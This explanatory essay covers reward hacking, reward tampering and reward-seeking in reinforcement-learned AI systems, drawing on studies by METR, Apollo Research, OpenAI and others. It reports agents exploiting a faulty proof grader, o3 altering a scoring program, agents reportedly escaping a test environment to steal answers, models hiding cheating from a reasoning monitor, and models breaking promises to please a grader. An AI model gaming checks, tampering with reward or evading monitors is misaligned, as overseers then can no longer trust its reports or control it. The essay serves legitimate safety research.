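Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of fault. The technology site tbreak describes a similar case in which nobody planted the cheat, a September 2026 study of 100 agents that proved theorems and shared a library of results. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one found a flaw in the automatic grader, and its exploit helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the exploit.

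It is less clear how much agents influence one another outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board. It points out that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged behaviour that had begun without it.

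### When the agent can change the reward it receives

In the reward hypothesis, reward is a "received" signal, and Sutton and Barto place the machinery that computes it outside the agent's control. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues examined what happens without that assumption. Their *corrupt reward MDP*, as Skalse and colleagues explain, distinguishes the uncorrupted reward from the possibly corrupted one that the agent observes. In *reward tampering*, the agent itself corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the signal.

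A correct reward function doesn't prevent this. Suppose the can-collecting robot's designer writes a reward function that matches the true objective exactly, rescues included. The program stores each reward in a file before passing it to the learning algorithm, and the robot can edit that file. Editing collects no cans, so the correct reward for it is 0. But if the robot writes 100 in the file, the learning algorithm receives 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, editing for ever yields a received return of 1,000, against 13.79 for the best policy that leaves the file alone. The algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour according to the number it receives, so if the robot ever tries editing, the algorithm will reinforce it.

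The designer could add a penalty for editing the file. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle prohibit every form of tampering if the effects of tampering show up in the state, so they don't think there is a sharp line between tampering and other reward hacking. But in practice the penalty passes through the same file, so the robot can overwrite it too. So besides writing the reward function, which is all the reward hypothesis concerns, the designer has to protect the channel that delivers the reward.

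The way the agent uses the reward also matters. If a robot predicted the results of each plan and evaluated them with its own copy of the correct reward function, it would score editing 0 and keep collecting cans. A robot doesn't have this safeguard if it learns from the rewards it receives.

When o3 altered METR's scoring program, it was tampering in this sense, although it was being tested rather than trained. An agent can also defeat a scorer without altering it. For example, a program that correctly compares answers with a key can still give full marks to an agent that has stolen the key. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

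### Which remedies work, and how far

Sutton and Barto end their textbook by warning that, in optimisation, it is hard to devise an objective that produces the desired results without undesirable ones. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Because a reward specifies the desired behaviour only indirectly, designers can't know how closely the agent's behaviour will match what they wanted until learning is complete. Sutton and Barto cite Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who made the same point with the story of a monkey's paw that grants wishes too literally. But they also observe that engineers and architects have used optimisation to good effect for hundreds of years, and that there are many ways to reduce its risks.

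Their second observation supports a common reply to worries about reward hacking, that each hack exposes a fault in a check and designers can fix it. The evidence on whether particular fixes work is mixed.

Telling a model not to cheat does little by itself. METR tried different instructions on a task where o3 often cheated, such as telling it not to cheat or to solve the task in the intended way, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also concludes that safety reminders and constraints in prompts give only superficial protection. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, which covers a later METR report, describes an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole even though its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds.

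More specific information works better. In Vaid's experiments, a note admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after a second warning. For this remedy to work, somebody has to notice the fault and warn the agents early. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

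A better check can stop a cheat from succeeding without stopping agents from trying it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw.

How much a faulty check matters during training depends on the kind of fault. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that the training of language models is robust to erroneous rewards. For random errors, this is easy to see. Suppose a check gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whatever the answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then receives an average reward of

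$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p,$$

which still increases with $p$. The faulty check ranks models by accuracy exactly as a perfect one would, so in Skalse and colleagues' terms the two are equivalent. The argument fails if the errors depend on something the model can control, as with the one answer in 1,000 that fooled the reward model. A check that is wrong 20% of the time at random may therefore be safer than one that is wrong 0.1% of the time in a way the model can learn to exploit.

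Developers can also penalise cheating, using a second model to detect it during training. This works up to a point, but it also rewards cheating that the detector misses. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning detected its cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's output part of the reward and optimised heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. METR therefore prefers to use the detector to find faults in the scoring function and then repair them, rather than penalise the model. It also warns that if obvious cheating disappears, developers should look harder for subtle cheating.

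Broader changes to training seem to have had a larger effect. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed several things, from the data for the first stage of training to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The flags also covered other misbehaviour besides reward hacking. OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits what can be concluded from such results, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

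The reply is right that designers can fix any fault they know about, and the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test suggest that developers can make cheating rare on tasks of a given kind. But the theorem implies that a repaired proxy is completely safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. In the chatbot example, a developer could stop at 100 samples, but would need some measure of true quality to know that 1,000 is too many.

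They also suggest using a learned reward only to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before anyone relies on it. The check works only if people can recognise a hack. METR found that in some cases recognising one already required reading the code closely and understanding the task, and it expects this to become harder as models improve.

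## Whether a trained system pursues its reward

A designer who could recognise every hack and repair every check would still not know what the trained system was aiming at. Sutton and Barto's statement that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward" seems to answer this, but it could mean any of three things:

- The training algorithm makes behaviour more likely if it earned reward.
- The resulting policy earns as much reward in training as any policy could.
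- The resulting system aims at reward, choosing actions because it expects them to bring reward.

An algorithm can favour rewarded behaviour without finding the best policy. The bird that was rewarded only for eating worms ate fewer of them than a bird that moved at random. A policy can also be the best without aiming at reward. The can-collecting robot's cautious policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. A robot that simply looks up its actions in these two rules earns the highest possible return, though neither rule mentions reward. If the designer then announced that rescues no longer carry a penalty, a robot that aimed at reward and understood the announcement would switch to the bold policy, but the robot using the two rules would still recharge whenever its battery was low.

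The reward hypothesis implies none of the three statements. It is the claim that a suitable reward function exists for every goal, and its truth does not depend on whether anyone has trained an agent.

### What reward does to a policy

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that many experts wrongly take it for granted that trained systems aim at reward. Turner had believed it too, even after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. The argument concerns policy gradient methods, a family that includes the usual ways of training language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ after an action $A$ in state $S$ by

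$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A \mid S),$$

where $G$ is the return and $\alpha$ the step size. The return determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the action. The policy itself only turns states into actions, and it needn't represent reward at all.

Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of tidying up, a 49% chance of wandering about, and a 1% chance of pressing the button that delivers its reward. It tidies up and gets a reward of 1. If the policy stores one score per action and $\alpha = 1$, the update raises the probability of tidying up to 73% and lowers that of pressing the button to 0.87%, even if pressing it would have brought a reward of 100.

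Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot earned the reward by recognising rubbish and grasping it, so training strengthens those abilities. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they helped to produce the action. Similarly, somebody who buys a pizza may become more inclined to seek the rewarding feeling if they were thinking about it at the time, but may not if they were just thinking about the way to the restaurant.

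Suppose the robot works out that the button controls its training. It would evaluate the plan of pressing the button using its current dispositions, which concern rubbish. Pressing the button would train it to press the button more often, which wouldn't put any rubbish in the bin. So Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button for the sake of reward.

Some learning algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximises reward, which would include pressing the button. But the proofs require the agent to try every action in every state many times, and Turner points out that a real agent that explored this way would soon destroy itself. Similarly, people can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and decide never to try it.

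The argument shows that a system doesn't automatically come to aim at reward. How unlikely that outcome is depends heavily on what the system tries during training. If the tidying robot presses the button even once, a reward of 100 makes the robot almost certain to press it again.

### Objections to Turner's argument

Some readers thought the point was already familiar. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had distinguished the objective used to train a system from any objective the system pursues. Others objected that a reinforcement learning agent maximises reward by definition. That definition describes the algorithm's purpose but does not establish what the trained policy aims at.

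A more serious objection in the comments was that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. A system that understands its situation well and works out which action will bring reward should eventually earn more than one that just tries to complete the task. Turner replied that training selects just as much for anything that always accompanies reward, such as getting rubbish into the bin. But this requires reward and task completion to coincide throughout training, which one critic called an extremely strong condition. Suppose that on one programming task in twenty, a faulty automatic check accepts only code that the user wouldn't want. A system that tries to serve the user earns reward on 95% of tasks, while one that tries to satisfy the check earns it on all of them.

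Turner's argument also applies less well to agents that plan, and Turner later limited it to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. A model-based agent can use the same rewards to train a predictor of reward, and then choose the plan it expects to earn the most reward. But the predictor may not have learned what reward is. If every reward in training came with a can, the predictor may associate reward with cans or with the number in the reward file, and only an association with the number would lead the agent to edit the file.

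These objections make reward-seeking more plausible, but they don't show that it happens. That takes evidence from trained systems.

### A correct reward and a different goal

The best-known early evidence is a video-game agent that Langosco and colleagues described in 2022. The agent learned to collect a coin in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. In new levels where the coin was somewhere else, it still ran to the right-hand end, often going past the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this agent as an example of a system that produces the right output for the wrong reason.

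Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward function correctly rewarded getting the coin in both the old levels and the new ones. But in training, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so the reward didn't distinguish between them. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, this one lost reward in the new levels, so it evidently wasn't aiming at reward.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and observed how they generalised to over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive generalisation, so agents may pursue whatever stands out rather than what the designer intended.

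A designer who suspects this problem can move the coin around during training, so that running to the right earns less reward than seeking the coin. This remedy may fail with a system that aims at reward, because a competent reward-seeker will get the coin wherever it is placed, and so will behave in training just like an agent that wants the coin.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

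One way to tell the two apart is to change what the system believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes, as with the announcement about rescues. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's answers.

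Stating the grader's preference in a prompt works badly, because models may treat the statement as false or detect that they are being tested. The researchers instead trained the models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preference as fact. None of these documents described how AI models behaved, so that the models would have no example to copy.

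Changing beliefs about the grader alone would not be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use style $f$, the measure is

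$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

To validate the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

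They then examined four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They tested three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Each test put two of four sources in conflict over the style: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over each of the other three as training went on. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' preference for one source over the other changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main sets.

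In another test, with higher stakes than the one about quotation marks, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but its task turned out to require the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
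| late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, $\Delta$ rises from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so those that praised task completion hardly changed its behaviour. But the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

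Reward hacking and reward-seeking also seem to be linked. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

These results are good evidence that some models act on their beliefs about the grader, and that this tendency can grow during training. They are weaker evidence about models in general. The main result comes almost entirely from coding tasks, and from one training run without the safety training a released model would receive. In some environments the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. Later models might also absorb the documents better, although the researchers checked this and found that it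 didn't explain the increase. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on another model, Olmo 3, but didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a small project for a training course, so it doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

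Evidence from inside other models points the other way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation apparently helped the model earn reward. Turner's argument allows for this but gives no reason to expect it.

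### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Designers need to know why reward-seeking might emerge in some training runs and not others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments like Turner's quantitatively. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

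A toy calculation shows why. Suppose each environment has its own trick that earns full reward there, while working out what the grader rewards earns full reward everywhere. Each training update multiplies by 1.01 the weight of every strategy that earns full reward in the current environment. The general strategy starts with a millionth of the weight of each trick, and the 1,600 updates are divided equally among the environments.

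| Environments | Updates that strengthen each trick | Updates that strengthen the general strategy | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 800 | 1,600 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 | 63% |
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 87% |

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, found a similar trade-off in its own toy model. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, no matter how rare it was at the start.

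The advantage of reward-seeking over sincerely trying to do what the user wants comes from environments where the reward is faulty. Variety alone doesn't create this advantage, because trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it would do equally well in the table if every environment rewarded what users wanted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motives that score equally well in training. For example, a system might want its answers marked correct, or want a high number in the training log, and it would behave the same way in either case until it could get only one of them. The essay also suggests *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable. A well-meaning model can then exploit the check while following instructions, so its reward falls less far behind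 that of a reward-seeking model. Højmark and colleagues warn that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

### Two different problems for the designer

If a system doesn't aim at its reward, even a perfect reward function is not enough to give it the designer's goal. The coin agent had a correct reward but learned to run right. Adjusting the reward values would not have prevented this. Its designer would have needed to know which other features went along with the reward in training, and to vary them.

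If a system does aim at its reward, the reward function matters more, and so does control over the reward signal, because the system has a reason to tamper with it. Its good behaviour also depends on whether it believes that a grader is present and will reward it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as somewhere between aiming at reward and not aiming at it. They routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that works only for the test cases, but their motives are still somewhat incoherent. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the setting, so a model may seek reward when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

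Testing is less informative about a reward-seeking system, because the system may behave well only when it expects good behaviour to score well. Penalising its bad behaviour may just teach it which situations the grader checks. The late o3 model kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but broke it in 87% of runs when it believed the opposite. Someone who saw only the first set of runs could not have predicted the second result.
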